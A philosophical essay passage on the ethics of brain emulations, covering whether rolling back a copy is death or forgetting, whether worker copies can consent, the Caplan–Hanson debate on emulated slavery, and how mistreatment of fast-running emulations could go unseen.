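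This view fits the deprivation account of death, which Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay *Death*. On this account, a painless death is bad because of the good life it takes away, not because of how it feels. How bad it is depends on how the life someone had compares with the life she would otherwise have had. An instance who would have enjoyed another 40 years loses those years, even if she never knew that the operator was about to act.

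The loss to the Ines of day 30 should be measured against the life the firm could have given her. An employer could argue that ending her took nothing from her, because the computer was booked for the next run and she would not otherwise have had a day 31. But a murderer can't excuse himself by proving that an accomplice would have fired if he hadn't, and the firm's lack of any intention to keep her running hardly counts in its favour.

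On Parfit's view, the Ines of day 30 should worry less. In his Branch-Line Case, a scanner creates a Replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. The Replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit grants that the Replica is a different person, because when Parfit pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. He still denies that his prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, calling it "about as good as ordinary survival" (Parfit 1987). He thinks what matters is whether someone will carry on his memories, intentions and character, a connection he calls relation R. Being the same person usually accompanies R, but one person can stand in relation R to two successors and be identical to neither. Others go further and say that identity itself can branch. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a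 scarily practical one* quotes Cerullo, who argues that each copy would keep continuity of consciousness with the original.

Probably few people on the branch-line would take much comfort from Parfit's view that dying while a Replica lives on is about as good as surviving. Suppose a surgeon on Earth offers to repair Parfit's heart. The Replica will live for 40 years whether or not the surgeon operates, so on this view the repair can't be worth much. Yet most people would give everything they own for it. A follower of Parfit can call this a prejudice that we would do better without, but it is a very deep one that he has to explain away.

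The comfort is also weaker for Ines than for Parfit. His Replica is only a few days out of date, while hers has missed a month and could have missed ten years. The restored Ines doesn't continue from the Ines of day 30, because they share a past but neither remembers the other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* points out that relation R seems to hold sideways, between branches, as well as forwards along each one. The paper presents this as a serious dilemma for Parfit, one horn of which is that R no longer matches what anyone ordinarily means by survival. Rollback raises this problem, because calling it survival means saying that Ines can survive as someone who split off from her a month ago.

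Philosophers disagree about this. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent leaned towards calling it survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Those who thought identity depends on psychology favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22 per cent, and those who thought it depends on biology favoured death by 70 per cent to 12 per cent.

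The branch view has a problem of its own, because some rollbacks are far too small to be deaths. Computers recover from memory errors by going back to a state saved a moment earlier. If Ines's computer jumps back a tenth of a second and carries on, a branch with its own history has ended. If that happens a thousand times a day, either she dies a thousand times a day, which is hard to take seriously, or a branch has to last longer than some minimum before its end counts as a death, and any minimum looks arbitrary. A defender could say that these are deaths, but trivial ones because so little is lost. That seems right, but the defender is then conceding that the badness lies mostly in how much is lost.

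### A loss that grows with divergence

Schwitzgebel's other versions of the parachuting accident suggest a view in between. If Shriya couldn't afford a backup for ten years, the shop restores the 25-year-old in place of the 35-year-old. If her last backup was made when she was five, the result is much more like death, because the child may well grow up into someone quite different. He asks whether death is therefore a matter of degree.

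Many of our other judgements also seem to vary with the age of the backup. Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, but the restored Shriya doesn't remember promising and dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. He thinks firefighters who can rescue either two humans or Shriya and Alaleh should probably rescue the humans if Shriya and Alaleh have backups from seven months ago, but he leaves open what they should do if the backups are ten years old.

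In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan tries to explain why a newborn's death can seem less bad for the one who dies than a 20-year-old's, even though the newborn loses more years. He argues that the strength of someone's present interest in a future depends on how good that future would be and how closely her mind is tied to it by memory, character and plans. He calls this a time-relative interest. A newborn's time-relative interest in her long future is weak because almost nothing in her mind connects to it.

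Invented numbers show how the idea might apply to a rollback. Suppose Ines's future is worth 100 to her if she carries on from today with all her ties to it intact, and the restored Ines would have an equally good future. If the checkpoint is a month old and today's Ines is tied to the restored one at 0.95, she loses 5. If it is ten years old and the tie is 0.4, she loses 60. If she is restored to the age of five and the tie is 0.02, she loses 98, almost as much as she would lose by dying. These losses depend on counting the sideways ties between branches as real ties. Someone who counts only forward ties would put the loss at 100 every time, and so would treat every rollback as the death of a branch.

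How often a firm should roll back an emulation depends on how the losses add up. The 99 monthly rollbacks discard as much experience as a single rollback after 2,970 days, about 8.1 years. If the loss is proportional to the days discarded, the two schedules are equally bad. If it grows with the square of the days, perhaps because people change more deeply the longer they go on, the single rollback is 99 times worse. Someone who counts each ended branch as a death would instead think the monthly schedule worse, because it causes 99 deaths rather than one. Two employers who both wanted to treat Ines well could therefore choose opposite schedules if they held different views about rollback.

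The number of days is a crude measure of how much a mind changes. Ines might spend a month on tax returns and hardly change, then decide in one afternoon to leave the profession.

A more serious difficulty is that small losses can add up to a large one. A firm that rolls Ines back every hour never takes more than an hour from anyone, so on this view each rollback does almost no harm. But Ines never gets to lunch, and if the firm carries on indefinitely, it takes her entire future, even though no single rollback takes enough to object to. In the example, the firm at least lets the hundredth run go on. One therefore has to judge the whole schedule as well as each rollback, and ask whether any Ines gets to live the life she was looking forward to.

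McMahan's formula also makes it less bad to end a mind that is only loosely tied to its own future, which a firm could exploit by building forgetful workers. But McMahan thinks the wrong of killing a person comes from the respect we owe all persons equally, and doesn't depend on the size of that person's interests. If Ines is a person, a firm couldn't justify rolling her back against her will by showing that she would lose only 5.

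With those two additions, the view that the loss grows with divergence fits the cases better than either rival. On this view, losing the tenth of a second is trivial and the return to childhood is nearly fatal. Whether the firm does its hundred runs in sequence or side by side makes no difference, because the 99 instances have diverged by a month either way.

### Deleting one copy, and deleting the last

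Aaronson reaches a view about deletion without asking whether emulations have experiences. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he imagines a critic asking whether it would be acceptable to "murder" an emulation by deleting its file, and says this may be the most pressing objection to his project. He replies with a general rule against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations or ideas, except possibly when their owner does it. Destroying them is worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace.

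He therefore thinks that deleting a copy is at worst like property damage if other copies exist, because someone can restore it. He put it a little more strongly in his 2014 talk, saying that deleting five copies out of ten is "at most like assault" (quoted in the newsletter Exolymph, 2016). He thinks deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience.

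Deleting a spare file seems roughly equivalent to property damage. If ten identical checkpoints sit on ten disks and someone wipes one, Ines loses no memories and no future, only some of her margin of safety. Even that loss can wrong her. Schwitzgebel imagines a Dr. Evil who deletes Shriya's only backup. She never notices and never needs it, but he has put her at risk, and Schwitzgebel wonders whether this is closer to assault or to reckless endangerment.

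Running instances are different because they diverge from the checkpoint. The checkpoint doesn't contain Ines's last 30 days, so nobody can restore the Ines of day 30 from it. By Aaronson's rule, ending her without saving her current state would irreversibly destroy a month of thoughts and adaptations, and ending her after a year would be worse. His rule therefore supports the view that the loss grows with divergence, and his comparison with property damage holds only for copies that haven't diverged.

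The rule leaves out what Ines herself would lose. Imagine that the last copy of her is running alone on a computer that nobody will ever visit again. If a meteorite destroyed the computer, she would lose everything, even though society would lose nothing. Or imagine that she has written down all she knows. Deleting her would then be a smaller loss to society, but not to her. Aaronson counts it as a great advantage that his rule makes no reference to anyone's inner experience. It is an advantage for a legislator who can't tell whether emulations feel anything, because the rule gives us a reason not to delete last copies whatever we believe about consciousness. But the loss to society can't be the main reason that murder is wrong, and the rule gives us no reason not to torture a copy if we leave its file intact.

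The exception for owners also has to specify who owns Ines's thoughts. If she does, the exception lets her end her own life, but if the firm that paid for the scan does, the firm could end it and the rule would not protect her from the firm.

The three views of rollback agree that deleting the last copy of a mind is as complete a loss as an ordinary death, even if the mind was paused at the time. If the only copy of Ines is a paused file, deleting it leaves no one who has merely forgotten something, no other branch, and nothing to compare the lost mind with.

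### What a checkpoint can do for a mind

So far the checkpoint has mostly served the firm. The same file could also protect Ines in ways that no human has ever enjoyed.

Rolling back an emulated person to an earlier checkpoint could rescue her after an injury. If a hardware fault scrambles her memory of the past month, she would lose almost nothing more by returning to a checkpoint from a month ago. The choice is harder if the fault destroys her ability to add but leaves her memories intact. A full rollback would then restore the ability but erase the month, though a stroke patient would still be glad to have that option.

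A backup could also save Ines in an accident. How much she would lose depends on how often someone backs her up. If accidents happen at random times, the average loss is half the gap between backups, which is six months for Shriya's yearly backups and half a day for an emulation backed up every evening. Ines can also reduce the loss by keeping a diary, which would tell her restored self whom she had met and what she had promised, though it wouldn't bring back the memories.

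Using rollback to escape a bad branch is more troubling. In Schwitzgebel's example, the restored Shriya falls into a depression that won't lift, and ends her life in the hope that someone will restart her from a save made before it began. This is a drastic treatment if rollback is amnesia, but if rollback is the death of a branch, it is suicide, with the small consolation that someone like her will be happier. She could act without deciding which view is right by asking someone to pause her, save her as she is, and start the earlier Shriya as well. If doctors later find a treatment, they can wake the depressed Shriya and offer it to her. This requires only storage, and on every view it is better for her than deletion, as long as someone does come back to wake her.

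Bostrom and Shulman suggest another use, as a safeguard against manipulation. An earlier saved state of a digital mind could review the results of later changes and approve or veto them. If an employer had gradually made Ines more devoted to the firm than to her family, the Ines saved on Monday might be horrified, and her opinion would be worth having. But people also change for good reasons. Many 20-year-olds would veto the people they become by 40, who could fairly object. It would be safer to treat the earlier self's opinion as evidence than to let her erase the later self.

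Storage could also make compensation possible. Developers may have to restrict early AI systems of any kind for public safety, and Bostrom and Shulman propose saving the systems' states so that people can compensate them once the danger has passed. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each instance when they end it, and Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the system's running cost on this. If full saves are too expensive, developers would keep enough to reconstruct the final state exactly, such as the starting model, the random numbers and all the inputs.

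At Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 8,000 terabytes for one mind, full saves of the 99 discarded endings from the hundred runs would fill 792,000 terabytes. Keeping one checkpoint and 99 lists of inputs would take far less space, but full saves would be much kinder to the branches that suffered. The only way to get from the checkpoint to the state on day 30 is to run the 30 days again, so reviving a branch from its inputs would put someone through the same 30 hours of migraine. Reviving all 99 would add 2,970 hours of pain to the 3,000 that the firm already owed something for.

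Whom the firm should pay also depends on what rollback is. If it is amnesia, the firm can compensate the last Ines for all 3,000 hours, because she lived through them, whether or not she remembers. If it is the death of a branch, most of that money goes to the wrong person. Saving the 99 endings would let the firm pay the right people on either view.

### When a stored file is worth keeping

Since a stored file feels nothing, storage is good for Ines mainly because it gives her a chance of more life. Its value to her is roughly that chance multiplied by how good the life would be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will restart her and give her 40 good years, the file is worth about two good years to her. It is worth nothing to her if there is no chance that anyone will run it, though it might still be useful to historians or to a court investigating what happened to her.

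If an emulation is still running, a backup of it is more like insurance. Ines benefits from having the backup the whole time, even if she never needs it.

Some people would add that storage can satisfy a wish. If getting what we want is good for us even when we never find out, then keeping the file does some good for Ines if she wanted never to be erased. It does much less for her if she wanted to see her friends again, because she can't see them while nobody runs the file.

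Keeping a file can also be against someone's wishes. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Benjamin C. Kinney asks what should happen if a person leaves a "Do Not Restore" order and the police want to revive her because she witnessed or committed a crime. Someone who means harm could also get hold of a file. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated mind, or copy it without leaving a trace. If an emulation expects whoever next runs her to mistreat her, each stored copy is a danger to her, and asking the operator to delete them all may be her most sensible choice.

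If the firm stored all 99 of the Ineses it ended, whether it had behaved well would still depend on whether it had set aside money to run them, decided when to run them, and made someone responsible for doing so.

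## Consent and exploitation of worker copies

Before technicians scan her brain, Ines could sign a contract that lets the firm copy her, put each copy to work for an hour, and then end it. If she understood the terms and nobody pressured her, her consent seems to answer many of the complaints one might make on her behalf. But Ines signs only once, and the copies do the work. The firm might also have picked her because she was the sort of person who would sign.

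### Who signs and who works

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) draw on earlier research with human volunteers. Donors to the Human Genome Project couldn't later withdraw their DNA from its public database, and the project barred its laboratory staff from donating in case they felt pressured. Feygin and colleagues would bar uploading researchers and their families from volunteering for the same reason. They also propose a long training period, like an astronaut's, so that volunteers who are going to change their minds do so before the scan.

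Feygin and colleagues imagine a donor who regrets being uploaded but can't switch the emulation off, because ethical rules now protect it. If the emulation is a person, those rules seem right, since a parent can't end a grown child's life out of regret. But in that case the donor's consent covers only the scan, and she had no right to promise the emulation's labour, just as she has no right to end its life. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether a contract binds an emulation that never signed it.

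Suppose that at nine o'clock an emulation named Ines agrees to let a firm start 1,000 copies of her, work each of them for an hour and then end them, while she takes the day off. At ten to ten, one of the copies says she has changed her mind. It is harder to decide whether the agreement binds this copy because she remembers reading the terms and agreeing to them.

The copy can refuse whether or not she is the same person as the Ines who signed. If she is a different person, she has agreed to nothing, even though she remembers signing. If she is the same person, she made the promise fifty minutes ago, but we let people out of many promises like this one. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the paper uses as a guide, lets research volunteers withdraw at any time. A court may make a singer who breaks her contract pay damages, but it won't force her to sing. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart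 Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. A promise to let someone end your life within the hour is about the last one we should enforce against a person who asks to be released.

Overriding a copy's objection on the basis of prior consent differs from the case of Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Most people think the crew were right to ignore him, but they did it for his sake, and he survived to be grateful. If the firm ignores the copy's objection, the benefit goes to the firm and to the original Ines, who took the day off.

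Bostrom and Shulman compare related instances of a mind to earlier and later stages of one person, and suggest that they may have collective responsibilities. A copy might therefore owe part of a debt that Ines ran up at eight o'clock, but owing a debt doesn't require the copy to stop existing.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes a being that splits into five, one of which dies ten minutes later. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this death is less of a tragedy than the death of a being who never split, and that this difference might affect who should take on risky tasks, especially if the split is planned. They seem right about how bad the outcome is, but that doesn't show that anyone may force an unwilling copy to take the risk.

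It is also hard for Ines to be well informed, and experience makes it harder. Hanson's plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each day, and only one of them continues to the next. After twenty years he has agreed to this about 7,300 times, and as far as he can remember, he has always been the one who went home. But every day, 999 of the 1,000 workers who remembered agreeing did not. His twenty years of happy memories shouldn't reassure him, because they come only from the workers who continued. An honest contract would state that nearly everyone who remembers signing it will have two hours left. He might still sign, especially if he sees ending as a kind of forgetting.

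Some emulations couldn't inherit anyone's consent. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation averaged from thousands of eager volunteers. She is none of those people, so we can't infer from their enthusiasm what she would agree to.

### Getting a yes from every worker

A firm could avoid objections from its worker copies by choosing whom to copy. Suppose one person in 10,000 would happily agree to an hour's work followed by deletion. The firm scans that person and runs a million copies, all of whom agree. Someone who interviewed the workers would find no dissent and might conclude that the terms were excellent, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 people would have refused them.

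The firm doesn't even need an unusual person. Suppose Ines has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes when a manager explains the terms. The manager saves her before the conversation and rolls her back each time she refuses, trying a different tone or a better joke the next time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one yes in 60 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Suppose an operator asks several copies of Ines, an emulated mind, to consent to work, and some refuse but one agrees. He then starts every worker from the copy that agreed. The workers all remember being asked once, politely, and agreeing, and have no memory of the refusals.

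Suppose a manager asks Ines, an emulated worker, to accept a job, and he erases each refusal and asks again until she says yes. Her yes is evidence of good terms only if she would be more likely to give it when the terms are good than when they are bad. The manager will get a yes either way, so her answer is no evidence. The number of refusals would be informative, but he has erased them.

Consent can be valid even when it is weak evidence that the terms are good. Very few people want to spend a winter in Antarctica, but we don't doubt the consent of those who volunteer. Likewise, a firm that finds someone who really wants the work and copies her hasn't changed anyone's mind. It is much worse to keep asking the same emulated person, resetting her after each refusal until she agrees, because this treats one chance answer as her settled view. If a man proposed to a woman 60 times and wiped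 her memory after each refusal, hardly anyone would call the marriage consensual.

Safety concerns could also lead people to select for compliance. Feygin and colleagues want the first donor to be passive and averse to conflict because they fear that an emulation might become superintelligent and turn on humans. Those traits may make people safer, but they would also make the emulation very easy to exploit.

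### Caplan's objection

The most detailed argument about this kind of selection is between two economists. In his first criticism of Hanson's book on Econlib, Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's description of emulations' social lives would be wrong. In a later post, Caplan (2016) set out why he expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in practice:

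1. Most people won't see emulations as human, so the law won't either.
2. Humans will choose whose brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in, so slavery will be an option.
3. Apart from morality and law, employers have only one selfish reason not to enslave workers, which is that they don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying removes that reason. An employer can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten the rest with pain if they do less.
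5. Human control is unlikely to weaken later, because kindness becomes more expensive as the economy grows and docile workers don't rebel.

Caplan explains the third step in his Econlib rejoinder. If a slave owner threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill 90 per cent of his workers. High quotas are therefore wasteful when workers differ in ways the owner can't see. But copies of one accountant can all do roughly what the best of them did, so the owner can set a very high quota and seldom have to carry out the threat.

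Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he never claimed emulations wouldn't be slaves, only that we have no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argues that most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that research on motivation suggests threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. He adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name some who are.

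Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution, though he admits this is only one example.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports finding no data on slaves and docility. He did find that docile people tend to be agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also neurotic. He also found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which suggests that owners valued at least one kind of obedience. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) objects that some of the other statements in Hanson's review are wrong.

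Caplan's two predictions are also hard to reconcile. In another Econlib post (2016), he says docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them. An employer with docile workers would have little use for the threats in Caplan's fourth step. Emulations might be terrified or docile, but an employer would rarely need them to be both, and consent is mainly a puzzle if they are docile.

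Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. This would give firms a reason to make volunteers attractive promises, but much less reason to keep those promises after the scan, when the volunteers exist only as files.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that humans could keep such close control. An owner who checked on typical emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. He added that slavery didn't usually work well in such conditions. That is a good reason to expect firms to use emulated managers, but firms could choose copies for that role based on their loyalty.

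Hanson seems right that extreme docility would make people worse at complicated jobs. But he grants that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and workaholic than today's workers, and a firm doesn't need much more submissiveness than that, because it can copy all its workers from one competent person who says yes.

Bostrom and Shulman say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they don't think consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult, because someone can engineer the consent, and because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to meet demand until its copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass".

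Even if nobody lies to the copies or alters them, and every copy consents sincerely, those who accept poor terms set the terms for everyone else. An emulation who wants her evenings free may find that nobody will hire her. Bostrom and Shulman therefore don't rely on consent alone. They want creators to design and treat AIs so that the AIs will probably be glad they were created. They also warn against making a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would endorse its own creation.

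### "She wouldn't exist otherwise"

An employer accused of exploiting a worker copy can reply that the copy would never have been started without the job, which an employer of ordinary humans cannot say. Suppose a firm runs a copy of Ines for one hour to check tax returns, and she enjoys the work and says she is glad to be there. Her hour was worth having and she endorses it, so it is hard to see what she could complain about.

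One answer is that exploitation can leave both sides better off. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer discusses a case in which a tug captain came across two ships in danger and offered them "£1,000 or no rope". The master of one ship agreed, and was better off than he would have been without the rescue. But an English court set the bargain aside and awarded the captain £200, because he had used the emergency to charge far too much.

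Suppose an hour of work by Ines's copy earns the firm twenty dollars, and the computer she runs on costs one dollar an hour. Under fair terms, the firm might split the nineteen-dollar profit evenly with her. Her $9.50 would pay for nine and a half more hours of running time, which a fair employer would give her as free time after her hour of work.

Wertheimer measures fairness by the price in a competitive market. In Hanson's economy, competition pushes wages down to around the cost of the computer, which leaves almost no surplus to split. A copy who gets only her running time is therefore getting the market wage, and on Wertheimer's theory nobody is exploiting her. That is hard to accept, because her competitors are largely copies of herself, and her employer can quickly create a thousand more, which employers of human workers can't do.

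Nicholas Vrousalis explains exploitation differently, as using power over someone to enrich yourself. This account seems to fit emulations better. The operator decides whether Ines runs, what she sees and what she remembers of their last negotiation. If she goes on strike, he can restart her from a copy saved before she thought of striking. Higher pay wouldn't change this power. Parents have nearly as much power over a baby, but they are supposed to use it for the baby's good, and they don't sell its labour.

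The employer can still say that the copy is no worse off than if he had never started her. This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong even though the person it seems to wrong would not otherwise have existed. Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) gives a very similar example, in which a couple who weren't planning to have children accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to produce a child who will be his slave, and spend the money on a yacht. Nearly everyone thinks the couple did something terrible, even if the slave's life turns out to be worth living. Kavka's explanation is that they created a rational being merely as a means. Another is that they wronged the child without making him worse off. Bradley and Saad accept in general that an act can wrong someone without harming them.

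Even if starting a copy wrongs nobody, ending her is a separate act. At the end of her hour, she already exists and could continue. If she wants to, the fact that she might never have lived doesn't justify ending her.

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple who give their son eight happy years and then kill him painlessly because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had expected to support him to adulthood, but few people would accept this as an excuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. Bostrom and Shulman extend a creator's duty of care to whoever causes a particular instance to exist, so an operator who starts a thousand workers would take on a thousand such duties.

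The comparison with parents doesn't settle how much the operator owes. A child needs years of support because it can't look after itself, whereas Ines's copy starts out as a trained accountant. The firm might owe her a decent start, such as enough running time to find other work, rather than support for life. But if every job pays only enough to cover the cost of running her, she may have few better options.

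The employer also can't easily rely on both this defence and the contract. If the copy is the Ines who signed, she already existed at nine o'clock, so the firm can't claim to have given her life in exchange for an hour's work. If she is someone new, she owes her existence to the firm but never signed anything. The employer could reply that personal identity isn't what matters, and that the copy is connected closely enough to the signer to be bound by her promise. But then she is also connected closely enough to have had a life before the firm copied her.

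### Workers who love to serve

Perhaps the answer is to create workers who want to do the job above all else. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen defends building intelligent robots that want to serve us. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants when it does the laundry. It didn't choose that desire, but neither do we choose our own. It is also hard to say who is wronged by giving the robot that desire, since a robot with quite different desires would arguably have been a different robot.

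Many people would be horrified if someone engineered humans to be eager servants, and might object to engineering robots that way for the same reason. Petersen replies that few moral theories can explain what would be wrong even in the human case, and that the explanations that do work don't apply to robots.

Critics of designing people who want to serve disagree about what makes it wrong. Chomanski, in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), grants that such servants could benefit overall and might even be autonomous, but argues that their makers inevitably show a vice such as manipulativeness. Adam Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), argues that designing them this way violates their autonomy.

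Schwitzgebel and Garza make a third objection in a later paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious probe that is delighted to fly into the sun for a little scientific data. They think the probe should value its life more than that, and that we should design such beings to appreciate their own worth and be able to question the values we give them.

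Chomanski's objection may be correct, but it leaves open whether the servant has been wronged. Whether a worker copy has self-respect is a more useful test. A copy of Ines who loves preparing tax returns but would refuse to die for one passes. A copy who cheerfully agrees to be ended after a single return seems to fail, unless she is right that she loses very little by it. That depends on whether ending a copy is more like death or like forgetting.

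Petersen's defence applies less well to emulations than to robots, because it works best when nobody with other desires existed beforehand. An emulation starts with a human's desires. If the firm adjusts Ines until she cares only about tax returns, it has taken something from the woman who used to care about her friends. Copying someone who already loves the work avoids this problem. It also fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that giving an AI specific motivations isn't generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be.

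Matt Cederholm, another of Caplan's commenters, suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. Mark Bahner replied that slavery is involuntary by definition, so nobody can enjoy it. His reply is about the definition of slavery and doesn't tell us how to treat an emulated worker who is happy today. Unlike a volunteer, she has no way to leave if she stops enjoying the work, and the operator may simply go back to an earlier saved version of her.

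### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, raises most of these problems. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, that of a graduate student named Miguel Acevedo. He is happy about the scan at first, but people later share and run it without his permission, and his attempts to stop them only spread it further. American courts decide that he has no right to control how others use it. By the time of the article, copies of him have lived more than 152 billion subjective years.

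Employers like Acevedo's scan because it wakes up cheerful and expects to help with some exciting research, while most other scans wake up disoriented and then become terrified. Operators have found that it cooperates best if they tell it the year is 2033. It becomes dismayed and reluctant if they admit that the original Acevedo is dead, so they usually say that he is enjoying his retirement. Heavy work drives it into serious mental illness within a year or two.

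Some of these wrongs would disappear if the copies were content, and some would not:

| What happens in the story | Does the wrong depend on suffering? | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Operators work copies until they become ill | Mostly | The copies are in distress |
| Operators lie about the year and about Acevedo | No | The copies agree to something they have misunderstood |
| The copies have no way to leave | No | Someone else has complete power over them |
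| Employers keep what the copies earn | No | The terms are unfair |
| People use the scan against Acevedo's wishes | No | Nobody respects his decision about his own mind |

The story's title refers to a real case of the last kind. According to a commenter on MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), the title comes from Lenna Forsén, whose photograph researchers used to study image processing, first without her consent and later against her explicit wishes. A photograph feels nothing, so only Forsén has a complaint. Similarly, if critics of computational functionalism are right and Acevedo's copies feel nothing, he would still have a grievance. The complaints about lies and unfair terms would then depend on whether a being without experiences can be wronged.

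Imagining the copies as content, with the rest of the story unchanged, should not reassure us. On a good day they are already fairly content, because they think it is 2033 and that they are pioneers. Bradley and Saad raise the same worry about Emma, whose apparent consent rests on deception. The obvious test is to tell a copy the truth and let him decide. The operators in the story avoid doing this because they know how he reacts.

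In a much kinder version, the copies would know everything about their situation, love the work, share the profits and be free to stop whenever they liked. Acevedo could still object that nobody asked him, and he would have good reason to demand an end to new copies. But he couldn't demand that people switch off the copies already running, because by then they would have wishes of their own.

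## Hidden mistreatment and how it might be prevented

Everything that happens to Ines happens inside a computer that the firm controls. Suppose an operator runs an instance of her at 1,000 times normal speed and torments her for half an hour. If subjective time is the right measure, that is about three weeks of torment. He then ends the instance and starts another from the old checkpoint. A human victim would have injuries and memories, and perhaps a neighbour who had heard something. The new instance of Ines remembers none of it and, if asked, would honestly say that the firm treats her well.

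Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill digital minds without anyone outside seeing it. Most of the harm might come from neglect rather than cruelty, since a firm that sees only finished tax returns has little reason to find out whether its emulated workers have migraines. Schwitzgebel and Garza think designers should make AIs that tend to provoke reactions suited to their real moral status. Office software that showed an emulated worker as a progress bar would instead encourage people to treat the worker as an ordinary program.

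### How much can happen between two checks

Factory inspectors experience time at the same rate as the workers, so workers who are visited daily go unobserved for at most a day. At 1,000 times normal speed, Ines experiences 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, between daily visits. The table shows how much subjective time passes for her during three ordinary gaps in supervision.

| Speed-up factor | Between daily checks | From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | While someone takes ten minutes to answer an alarm |
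|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 2.6 days | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 10 days | 26 days | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 7.2 years | 6.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 7,200 years | 19 years |

A short run is even easier to miss. An instance that lives for one subjective hour at 1,000 times normal speed lasts only 3.6 seconds of real time.

Honest firms would have this problem too. If a software fault left 10,000 instances in pain over a weekend at that speed, they would suffer for a total of about 72,000 years before anyone came back to work. In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2018), Sandberg discusses computers speeding up processes of any kind. He warns that people can lose control of a process that changes faster than they can follow, and that competition can make this worse by rewarding speed over safety.

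More human inspectors wouldn't help much. If each check takes ten minutes, checking Ines alone once per subjective day would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. An emulated inspector running at her speed could do the same checks with about 0.7 per cent of the computing that Ines uses. So other software would have to do most of the supervising, and if it suspects mistreatment, it should probably pause her before calling a human. A pause of a few hours does her almost no harm, but running her for ten more minutes could put her through another week of pain.

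### Isolation, theft and forced editing

Speed also cuts a mind off from anyone who might help, and an operator can isolate a mind this way just by changing a setting, which is much easier than what a human abuser must do to separate a victim from her friends. At 1,000 times normal speed, if a friend takes six minutes to answer a message, Ines waits more than four days. If she called the police, she would wait half an hour for the operator to finish a two-second question. In practice she could talk only to minds running at about her own speed, and the firm would decide which minds those were.

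Ines also couldn't tell if someone had stolen a copy of her. A thief leaves the original file in place, so nothing in her day changes while another Ines wakes up under the buyer's control. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a mind. Seizing a digital economy could also become a reason for war. An army that kills a country's people destroys most of what its economy can produce, but an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves the computers intact can take over production.

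The size of an emulated mind's file would at first give some protection against theft. At Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 8,000 terabytes, sending one mind over a ten-gigabit-per-second line would take 74 days, and someone might notice. But an employee could start an extra instance on the firm's own computers without transferring the file.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour publishing emulation software openly. They think openness makes the technology safer if people can keep the computers secure, and possibly more dangerous if they can't, because someone who stole a brain file could then get the software needed to run it.

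Editing is the hardest of these abuses to discover by asking the victim. An operator could edit Ines until she was devoted to the firm, and she would then tell any inspector that she was happy and didn't want to change back. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies also let an attacker practise. He could try a thousand kinds of pressure on a thousand copies, then apply whatever worked to every other copy of the same person.

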